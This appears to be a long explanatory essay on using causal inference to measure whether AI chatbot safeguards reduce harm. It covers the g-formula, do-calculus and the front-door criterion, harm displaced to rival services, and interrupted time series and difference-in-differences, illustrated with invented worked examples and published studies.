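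The averages may also hide members who became worse. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) notes that most research on Reddit's bans had covered only one or two forums, and that many of the studies reported average changes without examining why some users reacted differently.

### When harm also changes the safeguard

Companies often tighten a safeguard because harm has risen. The stricter safeguard changes the mix of users and therefore later harm, which may prompt another change. Because a causal graph can't contain a loop, it needs separate variables for each month to represent this process. Harm in January then affects the safeguard in February, which affects the mix of users in March.

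Hospitals face the same difficulty with software that predicts which patients will need to return. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists ways such software can alter the data used to judge it. Doctors may arrange more follow-up appointments for patients the software rates as high-risk, and patients may join or leave a hospital because of how well the software performs.

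In such a sequence, the first safeguard decision changes the mix, and the mix then influences the second decision. Adjusting for the mix hides part of the first decision's effect, but leaving it out confounds the estimate of the second decision's effect. The epidemiologist James Robins developed the g-formula for this situation in the 1980s.

Suppose the invented company sets its safeguard separately in 200 regions with equal traffic. In the first month, it switches the safeguard on in 100 regions chosen at random. The safeguard drives companionship users away, so by the second month they dominate in 40 of these regions, compared with 80 of the other 100. In response, the company switches the safeguard on in three quarters of the companionship-heavy regions and one quarter of the rest, regardless of their first-month setting. Second-month harm rates per 10,000 are as follows.

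| Region in the second month | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship-heavy | 20 | 16 |
| Other | 10 | 8 |

The company wants to know how much lower harm would be with the safeguard on everywhere in both months than with it off everywhere. Harm averages 13.3 in the 45 regions that had the safeguard in both months and 15.7 in the 35 that never had it, so it is 15 per cent lower with the safeguard. This understates the effect, because the company favoured regions with heavy companionship use when it assigned the safeguard in the second month. Comparing regions with the same mix of users gives 20 per cent, which is still too low because it leaves out the effect of the safeguard driving users away in the first month.

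Writing S₁ and S₂ for the two settings and U for the mix between them, the g-formula is

P(H | do(S₁=s₁, S₂=s₂)) = Σ_u P(H | S₁=s₁, U=u, S₂=s₂) · P(U=u | S₁=s₁)

Ordinary adjustment would weight the harm rates by P(U=u), the mix across all regions. The g-formula weights them by the mix that results from the safeguard's setting in the first month. With the safeguard on throughout, 40 per cent of regions become companionship-heavy and the rate is 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 8 = 11.2. With it off throughout, 80 per cent do and the rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. The safeguard therefore reduces harm by 38 per cent. The same method can evaluate a rule, such as doing nothing in the first month and then using the safeguard only in companionship-heavy regions. The rate would then be 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 10 = 14.8, so waiting until regions become companionship-heavy would be worse than using the safeguard from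 the start.

To use the formula, the analyst needs a record of everything that influenced each of the company's decisions and also affects later harm, as it stood when the company made the decision. If the company also reacted to the previous month's harm rate or to complaints in the press, the analyst must include those in u along with the mix. If it didn't choose the first 100 regions at random, the analyst must also average over whatever guided that choice, such as the mix before the first month. The formula still works if unrecorded loneliness affects both the mix and later harm, as long as the company responds to it only through the recorded mix. In that case, an ordinary regression that includes both settings and the mix would misjudge the first month's effect, because the mix would act as a collider.

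Positivity must also hold at each step. If the company always used the safeguard in companionship-heavy regions, the log would contain no figure of 20 to put into the formula. Over many months, there are soon more possible histories than regions, so analysts usually fit a model to each factor and simulate the rest. A company that launches a safeguard once, for everyone, has data on only one history.

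Feedback also complicates updates to the safeguard. Suppose a classifier sends a certain kind of request to a more careful model. The ordinary model produces harm in 50 of every 10,000 such conversations, and the careful one in 5. Someone who retrains the classifier on the new logs will see a rate of 5 and may conclude that these requests are safe. The new classifier stops rerouting them, and the rate returns to 50. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulate a mistake of this kind and define two quantities for detecting it:

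- The deployment effect is the average outcome with the system in use minus the average without it, here 5 − 50 = −45.
- The retraining effect is the average outcome under the new version minus the average under the old one, here 50 − 5 = +45.

Boeken and colleagues show that the causal graph alone isn't enough to calculate either quantity when the company can't randomise the deployment. It would be enough to assume also that deployment affects the outcome only through certain variables, and that the company has recorded those variables both with and without the system. For the rerouting rule, these might be the user's request and the model that answered, if the careful model sometimes answered such requests before the launch. But Boeken and colleagues also assume that the system doesn't change which cases arrive. Their method could therefore measure how rerouting affects a given conversation,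 but not how many users leave because of it.

### Harm that moves to another service

The total effect on one service can be large even if the total amount of harm hardly changes. Suppose the invented service has a million conversations in its first month, 200,000 of them about companionship, and the 800,000 work conversations all continue. For companionship to shrink to 10 per cent of the new total, about 111,000 of its conversations must disappear from the service. Harmful conversations on the service then fall from 1,200 to 680. Of the 520 fewer harmful conversations, 444 would have involved people who left, and only 76 are due to safer conversations among those who stayed.

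If all the missing conversations move to a competitor where 40 in every 10,000 are harmful, the safeguard has prevented 76 harmful conversations out of 1,200, or 6 per cent. If the competitor's rate is above about 47 per 10,000, the safeguard has increased harm overall. If only half of the conversations move and the rest never take place, the safeguard has increased harm only if the competitor's rate is above about 94 per 10,000. The company's log contains neither the competitor's rate nor the share of conversations that moved.

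Reddit's closures show how much the answer depends on where researchers look. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,201 other forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members did. They found no significant change in hateful language in those forums that they could attribute to the closures. But they also found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a rival site where successors to both forums continued, and concluded that Reddit had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

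*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened after two other communities moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers compared each community's 120 days on Reddit before the measure with its 120 days on the new site afterwards, leaving out 15 days on either side and allowing for existing trends.

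Daily posts fell by 55 per cent from their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73 per cent for Incels. The number of people posting each day and the number of newcomers also fell. Posts per active user rose by 31 and 123 per cent, mainly because casual members stayed behind. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames for The_Donald and 286 for Incels that appeared on both the old and new sites. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, averaging 127 and 320 posts in the earlier period, compared with 37 and 20 for all users. After the move, they typically posted less than before.

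The most active quarter of these users cut their posting by about 75%, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. These changes are less reassuring than they look, because some of them would have happened without a move. People in an unusually busy spell tend to post less later, and every matched user had, by definition, posted at least once on the new site.

Posts from The_Donald became more toxic, while those from Incels showed no significant change. Among The_Donald posts that mentioned the forum's usual targets, such as Democrats and the left, the share that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 per cent. Among matched users who had written toxic posts on both sites, the toxic share rose by about a third, so selection can't be the whole explanation. If the toxic share of all The_Donald posts rose by 42 per cent while their number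 fell by 55 per cent, the new site had about 36 per cent fewer toxic posts a day than the old forum. This rough estimate of the reduction is probably too favourable, since some members may have gone to other sites that the researchers didn't follow. Still, it suggests that displacement can be substantial without cancelling the benefit.

Chatbot users may find it easier to move than forum members do, because a person who wants an AI companion needs only another model. A forum needs other members, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the fall in activity partly to the loss of Reddit's ability to bring people in. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat users, only 17.6 per cent of respondents relied on a single service.

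Some users of AI companions have switched services after changes they disliked. Participants interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had transferred companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Le Chat, and in one case to a model on their own computer, usually by copying saved memories and instructions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) also found users who described their companions as something they could carry from one service to another. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, 137 posts concerned feature limits and migration and another 123 concerned alternative services, together about 8 per cent of the total.

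Other users stay and protest. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many people who were attached to it saw their companion as inseparable from ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that recreating it elsewhere made no sense to them, so they campaigned for its return. Interviews and counts of posts show that both reactions occur, but they don't measure the share of conversations that moves, which the displacement calculation needs.

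A restriction can also cause distress that no chat log records. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 changes at 19 services that people used for companionship, including new restrictions, removed features and shutdowns. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose on the services' Reddit forums immediately after a change. Changes that removed more of what sustained the relationship were followed by larger increases on several measures. These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical restriction. Unless a change cut off access completely, the study included it only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, which selects on a consequence of the change. Distressed users may also have posted more often after a change, which would raise the average even if nobody's distress had increased.

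Character.AI may soon provide an extreme case. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (October 2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would close the service unless a buyer offered to keep it running. It had about 12 million monthly users at the time, at least 2 million of them children, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Closing the service would end harm on Character.AI, but the effect on those users would depend on where they went next.

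## What can do-calculus identify that adjustment cannot?

Adjustment works only if the company has recorded enough to block every back-door path. If people who want dangerous material tend to avoid the safeguard, conversations without it will be more harmful even if it does nothing, and the company usually can't adjust for this because logs rarely show what a user intends. Do-calculus can sometimes identify the effect anyway, using three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(). The analyst applies the rules until only ordinary probabilities remain, which can be estimated from the log.

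### The three rules

Each rule equates two expressions if the graph passes a d-separation test after the analyst deletes some of its arrows. Below, H is the outcome and A is the variable the rule acts on. X stands for any variables already set by intervention, and W for any others the analyst has observed. X and W can be empty.

- Rule 1 drops an observation. P(H | do(X), A, W) = P(H | do(X), W) if X and W d-separate A from H in the graph without the arrows into X.
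- Rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation. P(H | do(X), do(A), W) = P(H | do(X), A, W) if X and W d-separate A from H in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of A.
- Rule 3 drops an intervention. P(H | do(X), do(A), W) = P(H | do(X), W) if X and W d-separate A from H in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into A. If A contains several variables, the arrows into any that affect W stay in place, and the same goes for a single A that affects W.

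Intervening on X removes the arrows into it, so Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation in the remaining graph. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of A leaves only its back-door paths. If those are blocked, observing A and setting A give the same distribution of H. In Rule 3, deleting the arrows into A leaves only the paths through which setting A could affect H.

The exception in Rule 3 matters when W is a consequence of A. Suppose intent affects both harm and whether the safeguard is on, and the safeguard sometimes produces a refusal message. In the log, a refusal message is evidence that the safeguard was on, and so evidence about intent. If the company switches the safeguard on for everyone, the message is no longer evidence about intent. Dropping the intervention would therefore change the probability of harm given the message.

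Rule 1 is not strictly necessary. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* points out that whenever Rule 1 applies, an analyst can instead use Rule 2 to turn the observation into an intervention and then Rule 3 to drop that intervention.

The earlier argument for the back-door formula amounts to one use each of Rules 3 and 2. It started from

P(H | do(S=s)) = Σ_z P(H | do(S=s), Z=z) · P(Z=z | do(S=s))

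Z contains nothing that the safeguard affects, so if we remove the arrows into S, no open path connects S to Z. Rule 3 then reduces the last factor to P(Z=z). If we instead remove the arrows out of S, only back-door paths connect S to H, and Z blocks them all, so Rule 2 turns the other factor into P(H | S=s, Z=z).

### The front-door criterion

The rules can also produce formulas that no single adjustment gives. Suppose that the invented service offers its safeguard as an optional setting for conversations about dangerous substances, and that people who intend harm tend to switch it off. The safeguard is a filter that replaces some answers with safer ones. An older filter, which nobody can switch off, already replaces a few. Write D for whether either filter altered the response. Intent affects S and H, the safeguard affects D, and D affects H:

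S ← intent → H and S → D → H

Nobody recorded intent, so no adjustment set can block the back-door path. But Pearl showed that the effect is still identifiable if D meets three conditions, together called the front-door criterion:

- D lies on every causal path from S to H, so the safeguard affects harm only by altering responses.
- No back-door path from S to D is open.
- S blocks every back-door path from D to H.

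The harm rate under intervention is then

P(H | do(S=s)) = Σ_d P(D=d | S=s) · Σ_s′ P(H | D=d, S=s′) · P(S=s′)

where s′ runs over both settings of the safeguard, whichever setting s the company is asking about. Suppose that half of these conversations have the safeguard on, and that the log shows the following harm rates per 10,000.

| | Responses altered | Harm rate, unaltered | Harm rate, altered | Overall harm rate |
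|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 50% | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Safeguard off | 25% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

In the raw comparison, the safeguard appears to cut harm by 62.5 per cent, from 16 to 6. The front-door formula first calculates the effect of altering responses, adjusting for the safeguard's setting. If the filters altered no responses, the harm rate would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. If they altered every response, it would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The formula then weights these rates by the share of responses altered under each setting. With the safeguard on for everyone, harm would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 9. With it off for everyone, harm would be 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 15 = 12. The safeguard therefore cuts harm by 25 per cent, and the rest of the raw difference is due to who switched it off.

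To check the answer, suppose we could see intent. Users who intend harm account for 10 per cent of conversations with the safeguard and 30 per cent of those without, so 20 per cent overall. Their harm rate is 55 for unaltered responses and 11 for altered ones, and everyone else's rates are 5 and 1. These figures reproduce the table. Averaging over intent gives 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 15 for unaltered responses and 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3 for altered ones, which matches the earlier answer.

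D is a consequence of the safeguard, so adjusting for it in the ordinary way would give a badly wrong estimate of the safeguard's effect. Harm is half as common with the safeguard on, both among altered responses (2 against 4) and among unaltered ones (10 against 20), but intent accounts for the entire difference. The front-door formula avoids this error by calculating the effect in two stages.

The derivation has an odd feature, which is that it must add an intervention before it can remove one:

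1. Ordinary probability gives P(H | do(S=s)) = Σ_d P(H | do(S=s), D=d) · P(D=d | do(S=s)).
2. Rule 2 turns P(D=d | do(S=s)) into P(D=d | S=s), because the only back-door path from S to D runs through H, a collider.
3. Rule 2, used in reverse, turns P(H | do(S=s), D=d) into P(H | do(S=s), do(D=d)). With S set by intervention, D has no open back-door path to H.
4. Rule 3 reduces that to P(H | do(D=d)), because S affects harm only through D.
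5. Back-door adjustment for S turns P(H | do(D=d)) into Σ_s′ P(H | D=d, S=s′) · P(S=s′).

### Do real safeguards meet the conditions?

Whether a content filter alters a response depends on the conversation, and what users write depends on their intent. Intent therefore affects D as well as S and H, which violates two of the conditions. It opens a back-door path from S to D, and another from D to H that S does not block.

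The error can be as large as the whole estimate. Suppose that altering responses does nothing, that users who intend harm have a rate of 100 per 10,000, and that everyone else has a rate of zero. Users who intend harm word their requests carefully, so the filters mostly alter responses to harmless users. With the safeguard on, users who intend harm receive 2 per cent of altered responses and 10 per cent of unaltered ones. With it off, they receive 4 and 20 per cent. The log would contain the same table, and the formula would again give a 25 per cent reduction even though the safeguard has no effect.

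The conditions would be easier to defend if something unrelated to intent, such as a capacity shortage on the more careful model, determined which responses changed, but few safeguards are designed to work that way.

A safeguard that users know about can also deter them without altering any responses. Someone who sees a notice that the service reports threats to the police may never type a threat. The safeguard then affects harm through a path that bypasses D. Even if intent had no influence on D, the formula would include the harm prevented by altered responses but not the harm prevented by deterrence.

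Positivity can also fail. The calculation used the harm rate for altered responses with the safeguard off, and there were such responses only because the older filter had altered them. If the new filter is the first of its kind, there are none, so the rate cannot be estimated from the data.

The same problems affect the original before-and-after log. The front-door formula could in principle remove the effect of unrecorded changes in users between the two months. But if filters alter companionship responses more often than work responses, a change in users will by itself change the share of altered responses. The link between S and D is then confounded too.

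Critics have raised similar doubts about the criterion since its first example, in which smoking causes lung cancer only through tar deposits and an unrecorded gene affects both smoking and cancer. Commenting on Pearl's 1995 paper, Cox and Wermuth thought that researchers could probably only rarely be confident that the hidden cause did not affect the intermediate variable. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) reviews further objections from David Freedman, who argued that the gene might affect tar deposits, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens, an economist, adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. He knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the criterion. The objection that a hidden cause might affect the intermediate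 variable is hard to answer for filters that respond to what users write.

### When the rules fail

If an effect is identifiable, an analyst can always remove the do() from its expression using do-calculus. Two groups proved this independently in 2006. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, took an algorithm that finds a formula for every identifiable effect and showed that the rules of do-calculus, with ordinary probability, can reproduce each of its steps. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, proved the same result and described the graphs in which identification fails.

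Completeness means that if no sequence of rules works, no formula based on the graph and the log can work either. There are then two models that fit the same graph and produce identical data but disagree about the effect. The table of altered responses is an example. Once the graph includes an arrow from intent to D, it allows both the model in which the safeguard cuts harm by 25 per cent and the one in which it does nothing. (An arrow permits an effect but doesn't require one.)

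*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) outlines a general way to build such pairs from coin tosses. In the simplest case, a hidden coin toss turns the safeguard on for heads and off for tails. In one model, a conversation is harmful whenever the setting doesn't match the coin. In the other, no conversation is ever harmful. In both logs, the safeguard is on half the time and there is no harm, because the setting always matches the coin. But if the company switches the safeguard on for everyone, half of all conversations become harmful in the first model and none in the second. The paper also extends completeness to effects within a subgroup, such as companionship conversations, and so to policies that choose an action based on what has happened so far.

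One common kind of failure is quick to check for. Pearl notes that an effect is not identifiable if the treatment shares a hidden common cause with anything it directly affects on the way to the outcome. In the front-door graph, the safeguard directly affects only D, and intent has no arrow into D, so this condition does not rule out identification. Adding that arrow would make the effect unidentifiable.

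These results depend on the assumed causal graph. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, stress that without causal assumptions, the same data are consistent with many different effects of an intervention.

Whether the effect can be identified also depends on what the analyst assumes beyond the graph. Suppose that intent affects both the safeguard's setting and harm, and that the company sends a reminder about the safeguard to randomly chosen users. The reminder raises the share of conversations with the safeguard on from 40 to 60 per cent and lowers the harm rate from 12 to 11 per 10,000. If the reminder affects harm only through the safeguard, it is an instrumental variable. The graph alone still doesn't identify the safeguard's effect, but it does limit how large or small the effect could be. If the effect is linear and the same for everyone,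 it equals the change in harm divided by the change in use, 1 / 0.2, or 5 fewer harms per 10,000.

Imbens emphasises a weaker assumption, monotonicity, which here means that the reminder never leads anyone to switch the safeguard off. Under this assumption, 5 is the average effect for conversations in which the reminder caused the safeguard to be on, and the effect may differ for other conversations. Parallel trends, the assumption that two groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard, is also not encoded in the graph.

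The completeness proofs also assume that the analyst has one log that covers all the recorded variables. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, considered the mathematical problem of identifying effects from such data closed. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm the earlier results but prove that completeness fails when the data come as an arbitrary collection of partial tables. In their counterexample, tables for three pairs of variables determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of do-calculus rules derives it. Outsiders often have only partial tables, since a company may publish harm by month and traffic by month but never the two together. An effect may then be identifiable even if they can't derive it with do-calculus.

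### Carrying a pilot's result to another population

Do-calculus can also combine an experiment in one population with ordinary records from another. Suppose the company tests its safeguard in one country by switching it on for randomly chosen conversations. Companionship accounts for 40 per cent of conversations there. The safeguard lowers the harm rate from 40 to 36 per 10,000 in companionship conversations and from 5 to 4.5 in work conversations, so it prevents 1.9 harms per 10,000 conversations overall. In the rest of the service, companionship accounts for 10 per cent of conversations.

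Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the problem transportability. An asterisk marks the new population, and the basic formula is

P*(H | do(S=s)) = Σ_z P(H | do(S=s), Z=z) · P*(Z=z)

The harm rates come from the pilot, and the mix comes from the new population's log. Both match the original worked example, where the harm rate fell from 8.5 to 7.65 per 10,000 under the later mix. The expected effect is therefore again a reduction of 0.85 per 10,000, less than half the reduction found in the pilot.

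The arithmetic is the same as in back-door adjustment, but the assumption is different. Random assignment deals with confounding in the pilot, but the company still has to assume that the safeguard works equally well on the same kind of conversation in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim make this assumption explicit by adding a variable to the graph wherever the two populations might differ, with an arrow into whatever differs. The formula holds if Z blocks every path from these added variables to harm once the company sets the safeguard by intervention. A difference in how often people choose to switch the safeguard on doesn't matter, because random assignment overrides that choice.

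Reweighting can fail when Z is only a proxy for what determines the safeguard's effect. Suppose the safeguard prevents 40 harms in every 10,000 crisis conversations and none elsewhere. If crises make up 10 per cent of companionship conversations in the pilot but 5 per cent in the new population, the effect per 10,000 companionship conversations drops from 4 to 2, and reweighting by the companionship label misses this. Reweighting can also introduce an error. If the users are the same in both places but the new population's classifier applies the companionship label less often, the pilot's overall result carries over unchanged and reweighting makes it wrong. The company can't tell from the recorded shares alone which of these cases it faces.

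The basic formula also fails if the safeguard changes Z, for example by driving companionship users away. The weights must then be P*(Z=z | do(S=s)), the mix that setting the safeguard to s would produce in the new population. If nothing confounds the safeguard and the mix there, the company can read these weights from the log as P*(Z=z | S=s).

Sometimes no recorded variable accounts for the difference between the two populations. If users in the new population exchange tips for evading the filter and those in the pilot don't, the safeguard will affect harm differently in each, and reweighting by type of conversation won't correct for that. A second pilot may help. Pearl and Bareinboim report that several experiments can together identify an effect that none of them identifies alone. They also acknowledge that judging where two populations differ takes more knowledge than drawing a graph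 of either one.

### Does anyone know the graph?

Many economists doubt that researchers know enough to draw even a single graph. Imbens thinks the hard part of causal inference is producing a credible graph, and that deciding what it identifies is secondary and much easier. He uses Pearl's example of farmers who fumigate their soil against eelworms. In Pearl's graph, birds affect the crop only by eating eelworms. Imbens points out that birds may also eat the seeds, and that fumigation may affect the birds' other food. If birds do eat the seeds, they affect both the final eelworm count and the yield. Pearl had noted that the effect of fumigation is not identifiable if an unrecorded factor affects both.

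Imbens argues that it is easy to think of reasons to add an arrow and hard to convince a sceptical audience that one is absent, especially where people act deliberately. He therefore prefers a few well-understood research designs to graphs with dozens of variables. He also complains that books on causal graphs rely on toy models and offer no substantial empirical examples. According to Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2014), Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin had already warned in 1995 that graphs "can easily lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence".

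Pearl replied to Imbens in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), arguing that economists lose nothing by using graphs because assumptions such as monotonicity can be added in the same notation they use. He thinks economists who avoid graphs have no reliable way to decide which variables to adjust for. He conceded "much truth" in the complaint about missing examples, but blamed the shortage on economists having been warned off graphs, and said that epidemiologists use them routinely. In a 2019 interview, Pearl argued that such graphs suit the knowledge researchers have because they require no numerical assumptions.

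None of this answers Imbens's main objection, that a credible graph is hard to find. Imbens has the stronger argument on the front-door criterion in particular. When Freedman criticised the smoking example, Pearl deferred to cancer specialists instead of defending it.

A company studying its own safeguard has an advantage over an economist or an epidemiologist because it wrote the code that decides when the safeguard applies and which responses it alters. It can therefore list the direct inputs to S and D instead of guessing at them. It has no such list of the reasons users arrive, leave or change how they write, so a derivation that depends mainly on the code is much easier to defend than one that depends on users' motives.

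## What if the safeguard reached everyone at once, or together with a new model?

The simplest rule a company can code is to switch a safeguard on for everyone on a set date. The analyst then knows exactly why the safeguard was on in any conversation, yet this kind of launch is among the hardest to evaluate. As in the original worked example, the analyst can't adjust for calendar time. P(S=1 | date) is 0 on every day before the launch and 1 on every day after it, so positivity fails on every date in the log.

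*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) notes that even an infinite sample would not fix this. Zivich and colleagues list four options: asking about a different population, asking about a different quantity, accepting a range of answers, or relying on a statistical model. The first two work only if positivity holds for at least some dates, and here it holds for none. The third gives a range too wide to be useful. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of the second month's conversations might have been harmful without the safeguard, so the safeguard could have caused as many as 7.65 harms per 10,000 conversations or prevented as many as 9,992.35.

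The remaining option is to model how harm would have changed without the safeguard. The worked example used a very simple model, in which only the traffic mix changed.

Companies launch protections this way, often several at once. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version of the service for teenagers with stronger safety protections, features to promote healthy use and additional parental controls. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this version also rules out romantic language and implied feelings. Adults, who remain outside it, are a poor comparison group because the launch came shortly before a new school year in many countries, and a new school year changes teenagers' lives much more than adults'.

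### A safeguard and a new model in one release

Suppose the invented service releases its safeguard on the same day as a new model, and the harm rate in companionship conversations falls from 40 to 36 per 10,000. Even if nothing else changed, many combinations of effects could explain the fall. The safeguard may have cut harm by 10 per cent while the new model made no difference. Or the new model may have cut harm by 25 per cent while the safeguard raised it by 20 per cent, since 40 × 0.75 × 1.2 = 36. A safeguard could raise harm if, for example, it interrupted distressed people with a stock warning that left some of them worse off.

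| | Old model, safeguard off | Old model, safeguard on | New model, safeguard off | New model, safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard helps | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| Safeguard backfires | 40 | 48 | 30 | 36 |
| In the log? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Both explanations fit every figure in the log. A billion more conversations would make the 40 and the 36 more precise but would add nothing about the two middle columns. Adjusting for the model version is impossible because every conversation with the new model has the safeguard and none with the old model does. Do-calculus can't distinguish the explanations either, because the effect is not identifiable.

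What the company should do next depends on which explanation is right. If it keeps the new model, the safeguard prevents 4 harms per 10,000 companionship conversations under one explanation and causes 6 under the other.

The company can still try to measure the effect of the release as a whole. Researchers who study smoking have the same difficulty, because governments that adopt one tobacco policy tend to adopt others. *Strengthening tobacco control research* mentions two remedies: evaluating clusters of policies together, and using Bayesian methods, which combine data with prior beliefs. These methods can help when policies often, but not always, coincide. When two changes always coincide, the data show only their combined effect, and the analyst's prior beliefs determine how the analysis divides that effect between the two changes.

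Randomising the whole release wouldn't separate its parts either. The Communities That Care study randomly assigned communities to receive either several programmes against youth substance use and delinquency or none. According to *Prevention Science and Health Equity*, the design could measure the overall effect but not the effects of individual programmes.

### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series uses data from before a launch to predict what would have happened without it. Suppose the harm rate in companionship conversations was 43, 42, 41 and 40 per 10,000 in the four months before the release. A straight line through these points predicts 39 for the fifth month. If the recorded rate is 36, the release appears to have prevented 3 harms per 10,000 conversations, whereas comparing only the fourth and fifth months gives 4.

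Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, studies this design for events that reach everyone at once, such as court rulings and pandemics. The main assumption is that, without the event, the expected outcome would depend on the date and other recorded variables in the same way as before. This assumption fails if something else that was constant before the event also changes. Cho's main example is handgun purchases after the US Supreme Court's Heller ruling on gun rights, which is complicated by people's anxiety about new gun restrictions after an election. On the invented service, the model version was constant for four months and changed on launch day, so the trend can at best measure the combined effect of the model and the safeguard.

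Analysts can test parts of the method. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) suggests choosing a fictional launch date before the real one and checking that the method finds no effect between the two. It also suggests checking whether the launch changed the variables used for prediction, because the method requires variables that the launch didn't affect. For example, if the safeguard drives users away from a chat service, analysts can't use the traffic mix after launch to predict harm. Neither check can detect an unrelated event that happened on launch day and affected only harm.

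The shape of the trend is also an assumption. If t counts the months from 0, the curve

43 − t − t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)/8

passes exactly through 43, 42, 41 and 40, but predicts 36 for the fifth month. According to this curve, the release had no effect. For the sixth month, the straight line predicts 38 and the curve 23. Few analysts would choose such a curve, but it shows how quickly two trends can separate after agreeing perfectly about the past.

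Cho points out that standard methods assume one shape for the curve and calculate the margin of error as if that shape were correct. Cho's alternative considers all the curves that fit the earlier data, up to a limit on their complexity, and widens the margin as the prediction moves further from the launch. The estimate is most credible soon after the launch, both because the margin is narrower and because other events have had less time to interfere.

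### A region that is still waiting

Comparison with a group that doesn't yet have the safeguard can help separate its effect from those of other changes in the same month. Suppose the harm rate falls from 12 to 9 per 10,000 in a region with the safeguard, and from 12 to 10.5 in a region without it. Difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Reddit's closures, subtracts the fall of 1.5 from the fall of 3. If both rates would have fallen equally without the safeguard, an assumption called parallel trends, the safeguard prevented 1.5 harms per 10,000.

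A waiting region can also separate the effect of a safeguard from that of a new model. If both regions received the model on the same day, the waiting region shows what happens with the new model and no safeguard, the combination missing from the bundled launch. The fall from 12 to 10.5 is then due to the model and everything else that changed that month, and the rest of the fall is due to the safeguard. If the waiting region kept the old model, the 1.5 difference between the regions is the effect of the whole release.

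The company could report this result as a reduction of 12.5 per cent (1.5 out of 12, the rate before the launch) or 14.3 per cent (1.5 out of 10.5, the estimated rate without the safeguard in the later month). The second figure is the better measure of whether the safeguard worked, because it compares the same month with and without it.

The two percentages differ only in presentation here, because both regions started at 12. If the waiting region had instead fallen from 24 to 21, the choice of scale would change the conclusion. Comparing absolute falls would show no effect from the safeguard, since both regions' rates fell by 3 per 10,000. But the waiting region's rate would have fallen by 12.5 per cent, and the same percentage fall would have taken the other region from 12 to 10.5. Its actual rate of 9 is 14.3 per cent lower than that, so comparing percentage falls would again give a 14.3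 per cent cut in harm from the safeguard.

*Logs with zeros?* (2022) sets out this ratio version of parallel trends and applies it to a study of bribes paid to customs officers in Mozambique. After a tariff cut, the average bribe fell from 10,527 to 465 metical for affected products and from 4,742 to 1,172 for others. The tariff cut reduced bribes for the affected products by 82 per cent if they would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as the rest, or by 93 per cent if they would have fallen by the same number of metical.

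The additive and ratio versions give the same result only if the two groups start at the same level or the comparison group doesn't change. More generally, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if the treated group is as good as randomly chosen, outcomes without treatment are stable over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. Otherwise, the analyst has to argue for a particular scale. The ratio version is more plausible for a new model that answers a fixed share of dangerous requests more safely, because the model would prevent more harm where there was more to begin with.

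Analysts usually support the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups moved together before the launch. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) re-examines a study of public infrastructure in Vietnam. Earlier data there made the assumption credible for some outcomes but not for many others. Roth and Sant'Anna caution that parallel trends before a launch are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards.

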